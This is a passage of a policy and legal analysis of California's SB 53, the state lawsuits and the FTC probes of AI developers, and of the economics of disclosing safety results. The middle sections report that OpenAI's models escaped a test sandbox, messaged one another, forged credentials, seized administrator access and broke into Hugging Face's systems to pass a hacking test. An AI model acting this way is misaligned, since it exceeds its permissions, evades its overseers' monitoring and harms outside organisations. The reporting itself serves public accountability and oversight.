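Lawmakers added the exception while amending the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists it among several changes that narrowed the proposal, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

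The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for doing so.

### Are the frameworks voluntary?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was voluntary when OpenAI first published it in 2023, but SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and lists failure to comply as a ground for a penalty. In July 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) still described the framework as a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement, although Nolan's own article in February had called OpenAI's commitments legally binding in California.

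Developers still largely decide what their frameworks contain. SB 53 doesn't set capability thresholds or require a developer to stop work at a particular level of danger. If a developer promises in its framework to stop, it has to keep that promise for as long as the promise remains there.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project made the first public allegation that a developer had broken its framework. It argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating for cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment, such as measures to stop the model from deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

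OpenAI replied that its framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

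To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, California would have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the one OpenAI had adopted under SB 53, since a developer could publish a separate document for that purpose. The state would then have to show that a High rating was enough to require the safeguards or, if the court accepted OpenAI's reading, that the model also had long-range autonomy. It would also have to show that OpenAI hadn't put the safeguards in place.

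Proving autonomy would be difficult. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also treated doubt about cybersecurity risk differently from doubt about autonomy. It applied the High rating for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of danger, but withheld the extra safeguards because the model hadn't demonstrated autonomy.

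The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it wouldn't help OpenAI against the charge that it failed to comply with its own framework. A developer that sincerely misread its framework would still have violated it, though a court might set a lower penalty.

Whether OpenAI was sincere would matter if California instead accused it of lying about its compliance. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. If its framework really was ambiguous, the company could argue that its reading was reasonable, even if a court later preferred another. The ambiguity would be a weaker defence against the charge of non-compliance, since OpenAI wrote the framework.

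The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how this happened. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but from 8 July they exploited a flaw in an internal service and got out. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

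An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had recently released, also took part, without the safeguards in customers' versions. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models to the break-in, and it announced this the next day.

OpenAI had missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported when the company published its findings:

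- Around 26 May, an internal team saw models leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that models had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

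### Did the models reach "Critical"?

Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it for cybersecurity if it fits either of these descriptions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them.
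- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Several safety experts told Fortune that the break-in seemed to qualify. But Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. For example, the flaws the models used may not have covered "all severity levels" if that phrase includes flaws that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. A few companies' systems also may not count as "many" critical ones.

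The description about new strategies fits the break-in better. OpenAI had asked the models to solve a test, and they attacked another company without being told to. The company's technical report concludes that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which makes it hard to argue that the targets were poorly defended.

OpenAI could make two replies, but neither seems strong. It could say that the models got in partly by using login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public, but human attackers also use leaked passwords. It could also point out that the framework describes what a model can do, while in July many copies of two models shared their discoveries over several days. But anyone who can run a dangerous model once can usually run it many times.

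OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. On 7 August it said it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It also said that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing, and that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face".

The statement about Astra shows how hard it can be to identify a misleading statement. The technical report, published later that month, says that a different model from Astra's family regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model's later training differed from Astra's, and its actions weren't part of the attack on Hugging Face. The August statement was therefore accurate. A reader might have taken it to mean that no model related to Astra had misbehaved, but OpenAI hadn't said so, and it announced in the same post that Astra itself might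 be extremely dangerous. A court would probably not find the statement materially misleading.

### What a Critical rating would have required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, even if the company does not plan to release it. Nolan quotes a promise to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

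OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model on 25 July, five days after linking it to the break-in, so a charge that the company failed to halt would mostly concern the weeks before. The outcome could depend on when the duty to halt begins. If it begins when a model gains the ability, OpenAI may have been in breach before anyone there realised it. If it begins when the company decides that a model is Critical, a developer could postpone the duty by postponing the decision. The framework's phrase "reaches a Critical capability threshold" supports the earlier date, but a court might hesitate to penalise a company for not reacting to something it didn't know. The warnings of May, June and early July would then be important evidence of what OpenAI ought to have known.

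OpenAI continued some of its work on Astra but paused the internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it also halted one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. OpenAI has treated it that way for the High level. If it does the same for Critical, California could ask why OpenAI continued any of Astra's development before the new safeguards were ready.

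### Did OpenAI have to report the incident?

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these.

The remaining kind of incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It requires no injury, and it doesn't count if it happened during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

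KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion seems to cover only tests designed to see whether models will deceive their developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. According to OpenAI's report, the models forged credentials and created their own administrator accounts in the company's systems, which a court could regard as deceptive.

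However, the state considered the incident to be below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A penalty for failing to report is therefore unlikely. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

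### What California would have to prove

| Possible charge under SB 53 | What the state must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to follow the framework | The framework required a particular step and OpenAI didn't take it | The vague wording of the thresholds |
| False statement about catastrophic risk or its management | A particular statement was materially false or misleading and concerned a risk on the scale the law covers | What OpenAI knew when it made the statement |
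| False statement about compliance | OpenAI misrepresented whether it was following its framework | OpenAI may have had a reasonable reading of an ambiguous text |
| Failing to report an incident | The break-in met one of the four definitions and OpenAI missed the deadline | Nobody was hurt, and the state has said the threshold wasn't met |

All four charges require the state to show that OpenAI is a frontier developer, and they depend partly on which of its models were trained with more than 10^26 calculations. OpenAI is unlikely to contest its status, since it has said that it complies with SB 53. The internal research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but size alone doesn't show how many calculations were used to train it.

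The outcome of a false-statement charge could depend on when the company made the statement. If OpenAI had said in April that its test environments reliably kept models off the internet, that might have been an honest and reasonable mistake. The same statement on 6 July, the day after staff found that models had taken over an internal service, would be much harder to defend. OpenAI reported that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the models' messages to one another. A court would therefore have to decide whether a company acts in good faith when the person making the statement doesn't know what colleagues have seen.

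By November OpenAI was saying that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. After saying this, OpenAI could hardly claim it reasonably believed that isolation was enough.

The state might not have to prove that the exception doesn't apply. SB 53 doesn't assign the burden of proof, but courts often place it on the party claiming an exception.

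### What the authorities have done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Fifteen states also demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

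California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) confirms. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint's allegations, which remain unproven, are that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.

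The choice of laws is understandable because courts have interpreted unfair competition law for decades, and it does not require that a risk threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. It also bans "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it.

### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature, is similar to California's law. It also requires large developers to publish safety plans and lets the state's attorney general sue over false statements. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January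 2027.

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

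The EU AI Act has no direct equivalent of California's bans on false statements, but it allows a fine if a provider gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. A misleading blog post would therefore fall under EU consumer law, if it influenced consumers' purchases.

The AI Act's text requires developers to assess and reduce risk. The requirement for a written framework comes from a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, although Nolan reported that the Act makes a document like the Preparedness Framework mandatory. Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign must find another way. California's law is stricter on this point because it requires a written framework directly.

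California's law is also clearer about models that never leave the company. The AI Act mainly covers models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and exempts research and testing before that. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that Europe's rules cover the internal model OpenAI blamed. SB 53 did not require a release report for that model, but it did require OpenAI to cover the model in its framework and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

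SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws through a defence bill (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Congress left the proposal out of the bill, but in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Both California and OpenAI were still treating SB 53 as binding in the second half of 2026.

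### Does the law reward silence and vagueness?

Like the reasonable-basis rule, a ban on false statements can give companies a reason to say less. SB 53 largely avoids this problem for large developers by requiring them to publish a framework and report their results. A developer that released a model without saying anything about catastrophic risk would face the same maximum penalty as one that lied about it.

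The law does much less to prevent vagueness. Developers must describe how they define their thresholds, but they don't have to state them as test scores. A threshold worded as "reasonably hardened targets" is harder to enforce than "succeeds on at least 12 of these 15 simulated networks", so a cautious lawyer might recommend the vaguer wording. OpenAI has already relied on ambiguity in its framework once, over GPT-5.3-Codex. Release reports can also lack detail, because the law requires only summaries.

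Developers can also weaken a promise instead of breaking it. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain levels of danger. Legal liability may have contributed, but competition also gives developers a reason to weaken promises, and some promises were probably impractical from the start.

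SB 53 at least makes such retreats visible, because the developer must publish each material change and justify it. A false justification could break the law. But developers have 30 days to publish a change, so they can release a model under new rules before disclosing them. Requiring developers to publish a weaker threshold before relying on it would prevent this and make it easier to tell a change of policy from a breach.

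## When a developer's safety claims are treated as advertising

At least eleven states, including California, have sued OpenAI since June 2026, mostly under consumer protection laws, and the FTC is investigating the company. Much of this effort depends on treating a developer's safety statements like any other claim made to sell a product.

"We care deeply about safety" is probably puffery, but "we tested this model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it" is an objective claim. The second claim can mislead customers, just as it can mislead investors, if the developer leaves out alarming results.

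The word "safe" is harder to judge, because nobody expects a kitchen knife or a chatbot never to hurt anyone. A reasonable customer might take it to mean that serious harm is rare and that the company isn't hiding a danger it knows about. Even if only one conversation in a million encouraged self-harm, a chatbot that held 500 million conversations a day would encourage it 500 times a day. International Harvester defeated the deception charge over its tractors because accidents were rare and it had said nothing about the fuel caps. A developer that advertises its model as safe has made a claim about safety, so rarity alone may not protect it.

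### Is a system card an advertisement?

The First Amendment protects false statements in scientific or political debate much more than it protects misleading commercial speech. Developers will probably argue that their system cards and research posts count as scientific or political debate.

The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds once made a similar argument. In 1985 it paid newspapers and magazines to run "Of Cigarettes and Science", an essay about a large study of heart disease. The FTC alleged that the essay misrepresented the study and left out that men who quit smoking had a significantly lower rate of death from heart disease than men who continued. An administrative law judge dismissed the case because he considered the essay protected opinion. The Commission reinstated it in 1988, reasoning that a paid message about a product's health effects could be commercial speech even if it didn't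 mention a brand or a price. The company later settled.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court considered press releases and letters to newspapers and universities in which Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held, by four votes to three, that these statements could be commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations, to an audience that included its customers, in order to protect its sales. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on the question.

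By these standards, a launch announcement that calls a model safe is clearly commercial. A system card could be classified as commercial or not. It describes the dangers of a particular product, it comes from the seller, and a hospital or bank may read it before deciding what to connect to the model. But much of it consists of technical results for researchers, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a report, so publishing one is weaker evidence that the developer is trying to sell something. A developer would have a much weaker case that its card is not commercial if its advertisements said "thoroughly tested, see our system card", because the card would then be the evidence for an advertised claim.

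Whether a statement in an interview is treated as advertising depends on what the executive says. When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit against OpenAI, she quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as telling Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). That remark is an opinion about policy and would hardly persuade anyone that ChatGPT is safe. If Altman had said that ChatGPT never gives dangerous medical advice, he would have been making a factual claim about his product to an audience that included many customers.

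The FTC doesn't have to show that a customer relied on a safety claim, but the claim must be material, meaning it is likely to affect customers' decisions about the product. Few subscribers read system cards, so the agency would have an easier case against a claim on the company's home page or in a system card that business buyers use to compare models.

### What the states accuse OpenAI of saying

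Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Because the states filed separately, their courts could reach different conclusions about the same sentence. Texas followed on 23 October (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*) and California on 16 November.

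The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. The table lists some of the disputed statements. The last row comes from California's complaint and the others from the eight states' suits.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What the states say happened | A difficulty for the court |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe and suitable for teenagers | It encouraged suicide and self-harm, fed delusions and helped people plan violence | How rare these harms must be for "safe" to be fair |
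| ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" | It gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice | Whether the phrase is puffery |
| The app is suitable from age 12 or 13 | It exposed children to serious harm | What an age rating implies about testing |
| OpenAI would devote more of its computing power to safety research | It did not keep the pledge | Whether it meant to keep the pledge when it made it |
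| OpenAI monitors its models closely and tests them in secure environments | Its agents escaped and attacked other organisations | Whether customers cared about this when choosing a product |

The last difficulty is that the assurance about test environments describes how OpenAI makes its models, not what ChatGPT does for a subscriber. Nike's statements about its factories also described how products were made, and some customers choose products partly by how the maker behaves. A bank might also reasonably worry about buying software from a company that can't contain its own experiments. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the assurances misled both OpenAI's customers and the wider public.

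Arkansas's suit against OpenAI shows how far a state may try to extend consumer law. The state seeks $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as one violation, the basic penalty would be $1 billion. Arkansas also wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. It wants the company to stop making models that can improve themselves until it can show that they will act in line with human values.

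The usual remedy for a false advertisement is to stop running it and compensate the people it misled. A ban on testing addresses the danger itself, so Arkansas will probably have to explain why a law on deceptive trade practices allows such a ban. Iowa's separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents may make a ban easier to justify there.

OpenAI has mostly answered by describing its protections. It said that users under 18 need a parent's permission and that the teenage version has safeguards to reduce exposure to subjects such as self-harm and violence (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

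The average doesn't disprove the accusation, because a small number of vulnerable teenagers could still be spending hours on ChatGPT. The safeguards are more relevant. If OpenAI has good evidence of how often they work, it could support the company's claims, but the states also allege that some are easy to get around. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### The FTC's investigation

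The FTC has investigated OpenAI before. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand in which the agency asked how the company handled the risk that ChatGPT would make false and harmful statements about real people. The FTC also asked about a leak of users' data. It announced no charges.

An FTC official confirmed a much broader investigation on 30 September 2026. Its subjects include OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit evaluator METR (Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The day before, technology leaders had signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The FTC had opened the investigation in the summer, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's report of that incident can't have prompted it.

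On 14 October, the same day as the eight states' suits, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, reports that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. With both incident records and marketing materials, the FTC can compare what a company was saying with what its staff knew at the time.

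On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them. Anthropic told investors that day that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected to keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, suggests that the demands confirm that warning. This is hard to judge while the other recipients remain unknown.

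METR is an unusual subject for the FTC because it doesn't sell an AI model, and the FTC Act generally doesn't cover genuine non-profits. The FTC can still demand information from an organisation it couldn't charge, and METR's records could show whether a developer's public account of a test matched the private results. The FTC planned to send demands to developers first and then to outside AI organisations. Evaluators who expect lawyers to read their emails may be slower to write that a result worries them.

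If the FTC brings a case, it will have to connect the incidents to consumers. No advertisement misled Hugging Face, and Ferguson wrote in 2024 that Congress had given the agency no power to regulate AI as such. He has since agreed with other officials that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. A charge that a company lied to customers about its safeguards would fit both positions. A charge that it tested its models carelessly would probably have to rely on the FTC's power over unfair practices, which requires substantial injury to consumers. The agency had announced no charges from the investigation by early December 2026.

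### Steering a model's answers

The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 concerns a subtler deception, in which a company's marketing leads users to expect accuracy but the company secretly puts another aim first.

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that a company could avoid deceiving users by disclosing the other aim clearly enough to change what they expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. A company could also deceive users by misrepresenting how often its model makes mistakes.

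This could affect safety measures too. When GPT-5.2 refused to answer a biology question, the user could see the refusal. But some of its answers were deliberately limited, and a student who received one might have thought it was the best the model could do. The FTC was mainly concerned with ideological aims, but its reasoning seems to cover this case. A developer could reduce the risk by telling users prominently that the model may hold back on dangerous subjects, and this disclosure wouldn't help an attacker much.

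Critics object that the FTC would be policing speech. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares steering a model to editing, and cites Supreme Court decisions that protect both video games and social media companies' choices about what to show. Its example is Truthly, a chatbot that advertises a Catholic point of view and promises to tell users the truth. To decide whether that promise was false, the FTC might have to judge religious claims. In 2004 the agency declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to evaluate the news itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Its *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) says the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

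These objections are strongest when a company has promised only something general, such as helpful answers, and much weaker when it has made a specific promise. If a developer advertised that it never adjusts answers for political reasons, the FTC could check the model's instructions and training records without deciding whether any answer was true. Techdirt also complains that the proposal doesn't identify any deceived consumers. The FTC doesn't need one to prove deception, but a few real examples would have helped companies understand what it wants to prohibit.

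The statement was still a proposal when DiResta wrote on 19 August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it since. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC interprets Section 5, so the agency would still have to prove deception in each case.

### When candour becomes evidence

OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in, including the warnings its staff had missed. The eight states now cite the company's admissions about the incident in their complaints. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI also admitted to the office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that the attack was therefore foreseeable.

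A company's honest report of a problem can be used to show that its earlier assurance was false. If the company warned of the danger early, the warning can also show that it knew of the danger when it gave the assurance. Publishing a system card may do little to protect the company. If it promises safety on its home page but describes serious failures in the card, a court could treat the card as proof of what the company knew, yet decide that the card didn't correct the promise because ordinary customers never read it.

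Silence probably wouldn't have protected OpenAI, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and investigators can compel companies to hand over their records. California also accuses OpenAI of too little candour, alleging that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI could have reduced its exposure by promising less, since an incident report can't contradict an assurance the company never gave. But that wouldn't have protected it from California's nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on a false advertisement.

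The incentive to stay silent is stronger for failures that nobody outside the company has noticed. Suppose disclosing one would cost a developer $20 million in penalties and settlements. If it stays silent, it has a one in ten chance of being caught and paying $100 million. The expected cost of silence is then $10 million, half the cost of disclosure. To make disclosure cheaper than silence, the law would have to cut the cost of disclosure below $10 million, raise the penalty for a hidden failure above $200 million, or raise the chance of discovery above one in five.

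Regulators can reduce penalties for companies that come forward, much as the SEC gave Presto Automation credit for cooperating. The reduction works best if companies know about it in advance and lose it if they leave out something important. SB 53's good-faith exception also helps because it lets a developer admit that an honest assurance turned out to be wrong without admitting that it broke the ban on false statements. However, the exception doesn't apply to consumer protection suits like the eight states'. Penalties counted per user, like those Arkansas might seek, make disclosure riskier for developers.

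Aviation law offers stronger protection. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual findings. Lawmakers could do the same for reports on AI incidents, but the rule works in aviation largely because an independent board writes the report. If a developer could make its own account inadmissible, it might put its most damaging facts there to make them harder to use against it. Lawmakers would need to protect only the report, so that an injured person could still prove the underlying facts from logs, emails and testimony.

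A duty to report incidents would also help, because honest companies would no longer be the only ones supplying evidence against themselves. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, announced that AI companies must give immediate notice of incidents and fix them. Ferguson co-chairs the body and also runs the FTC, so companies may suspect that whatever they report will reach FTC investigators. They would probably report more openly if the government said in advance which reports it could use to seek penalties.

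On the day the eight states sued, OpenAI said it would keep sharing details of incidents, Stan reports. A company can keep that promise and still publish much less, for instance by describing an attack but leaving out when its staff first saw the warning signs.

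## What companies should have to disclose

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, every company will disclose what it knows about its product's quality, good or bad, because buyers will assume the worst of any company that stays silent. If those conditions held for AI, lawmakers would have little reason to require disclosure.

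### When silence gives a company away

Suppose three companies sell similar products with true quality scores of 90, 60 and 30. Each company knows its own score. Buyers know the three scores but not which company has which, and they pay according to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes a score, buyers expect the average, 60. The company with 90 will publish, because it can then charge more. The two silent companies now average 45, so the company with 60 will publish as well. Only the company with 30 stays silent, and buyers can work out its score anyway.

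The argument fails if publishing is expensive. If a credible test costs each company the equivalent of 20 points, the company with 60 would be left with 40. It does better by staying silent and letting buyers assume 45, and buyers then can't tell the middling product from the bad one.

It also fails if buyers can't check the scores. The company with 30 could claim 90, so sensible buyers would ignore every score, and the company that really has 90 would gain nothing by publishing. The reasonable basis rule helps because it makes inventing a score risky.

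Buyers may not know whether a company has run a test. Suppose half of all companies have tested their products, regardless of quality, and those that scored 90 or 60 publish their results. The companies that publish nothing are the untested ones, whose products average 60, and those that tested and scored 30. Their products average 52.5 overall, and buyers can't tell a company that knows its product is bad from one that never tested it. This probably matters most for dangerous capabilities, since few customers know which hacking tests exist, let alone which ones a developer has run.

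Companies and their audiences also need to agree on what counts as good news. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), a company may do best by saying nothing when it is unsure what its audience prefers. A security firm may want a model that is good at breaking into networks, while a hospital may find the same skill alarming.

A law could require companies to publish every result they have, but this might discourage testing. If an untested product is equally likely to score 90, 60 or 30, buyers who know it hasn't been tested would assume the average, 60. Testing and publishing would also yield 60 on average, so the company could skip the test and save the cost. Where ignorance is dangerous, the law therefore needs to require testing as well as disclosure.

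### One figure for two audiences

A high score on a test of hacking skill may attract buyers, but it may also lead regulators to impose restrictions. A developer that reports to the two groups separately can give buyers a high figure and regulators a low one.

Farrell and Gibbons studied this problem in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), for statements that carry no direct penalty and that nobody can verify. They showed that a second audience can make a speaker either more honest or less honest with the first.

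Suppose a developer can call its model strong or weak at hacking. Telling buyers the model is strong brings in $100 million in sales if the claim is true, but only $20 million if it is false, because disappointed customers soon cancel. Telling regulators the model is strong leads to restrictions that cost the developer $50 million either way. If it can speak to each audience privately, the developer will always tell buyers that the model is strong and regulators that it is weak, so neither learns anything. If it has to make a single public statement, it gains $50 million by calling a strong model strong and loses $30 million by calling a weak model strong. It therefore does best by telling the truth, and both audiences can believe it.

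With different numbers, the public statement would be uninformative, because the developer would call every model weak if the restrictions cost $150 million and every model strong if they cost $10 million. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) found cases where private statements can be informative but no public statement is credible. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding an audience changes communication, though a laboratory game can't show how large the effect would be for AI companies.

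Regulators could require a developer to use the same test results in its advertisements, its prospectus and its reports to officials. A single figure would be harder to overstate or understate than two separate ones, because anyone could compare it with what the developer says elsewhere.

### Six possible duties

| Duty | Fault it catches | Cost | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the test behind each numerical claim | Invented figures, and tests of something other than what the advertisement promises | Small if the company has run the test | Replace the number with "highly accurate" |
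| State the version and settings | Results from a different version, or from settings that customers don't get | Almost nothing | Put them where few customers will look |
| Report uncertainty | Small tests, and leads that could be luck | A short calculation | Give a precise range for a badly chosen set of tasks |
| Report the best result found and the effort spent finding it | Dangerous abilities that a weak test missed | Skilled testers and computing power | Count routine work as effort |
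| Register tests before running them | Unpublished failures, and thresholds that move after the results arrive | Paperwork and some delay | Run the test secretly, then register it |
| Correct claims when the product changes | Old results attached to new versions | Repeated testing | Call a large update minor |

A developer should publish a model's usual test result, so customers know what to expect, and its best result, so people can judge how dangerous it could be, along with the settings used for each. If the model failed a test, the developer should also disclose how long the testers worked on it, since that could be an afternoon or three months.

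To register a test, a company would file a dated description of the product version, tasks, settings and scoring, and state which results would count as success or danger. It would later add the result, whatever it was, or explain why it had abandoned the test. The registry could keep the description sealed until then so rivals couldn't learn the company's plans.

Registration shows readers how many tests a company ran to get the result it advertises. Suppose a company tries 20 changes to a product, none of which helps, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement. The chance that at least one change will look successful is about 64%. If the company advertises one success, readers who can also see the other 19 results will find it less convincing.

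Cheating on test registration would be easier in AI than in medicine. A drug company would struggle to hide a trial with 2,000 patients, but an AI developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon and see the score before registering the test. Regulators could make this harder by requiring companies to log every test, or by accepting only results on tasks the company hadn't seen.

The duty to correct claims depends on which updates count. A California law on training data, AB 2013, counts an update as substantial if it materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. But a company might not know whether performance has changed until it tests the new version. A clearer rule would require companies to rerun the advertised test after every update and change the claim if the score falls by more than, say, three percentage points. Companies that rent models from a supplier would also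 need the supplier to tell them about updates.

### A sample record

Alder 3.1 is a fictional model that writes and repairs software. Its developer advertises that it "fixed 78% of bugs on the first attempt in our test". The public record behind that claim and behind a finding about hacking might look like this.

| | Sales claim | Dangerous-capability finding |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Fixed 78% of bugs on the first attempt | Can find and exploit unknown software flaws, though not often |
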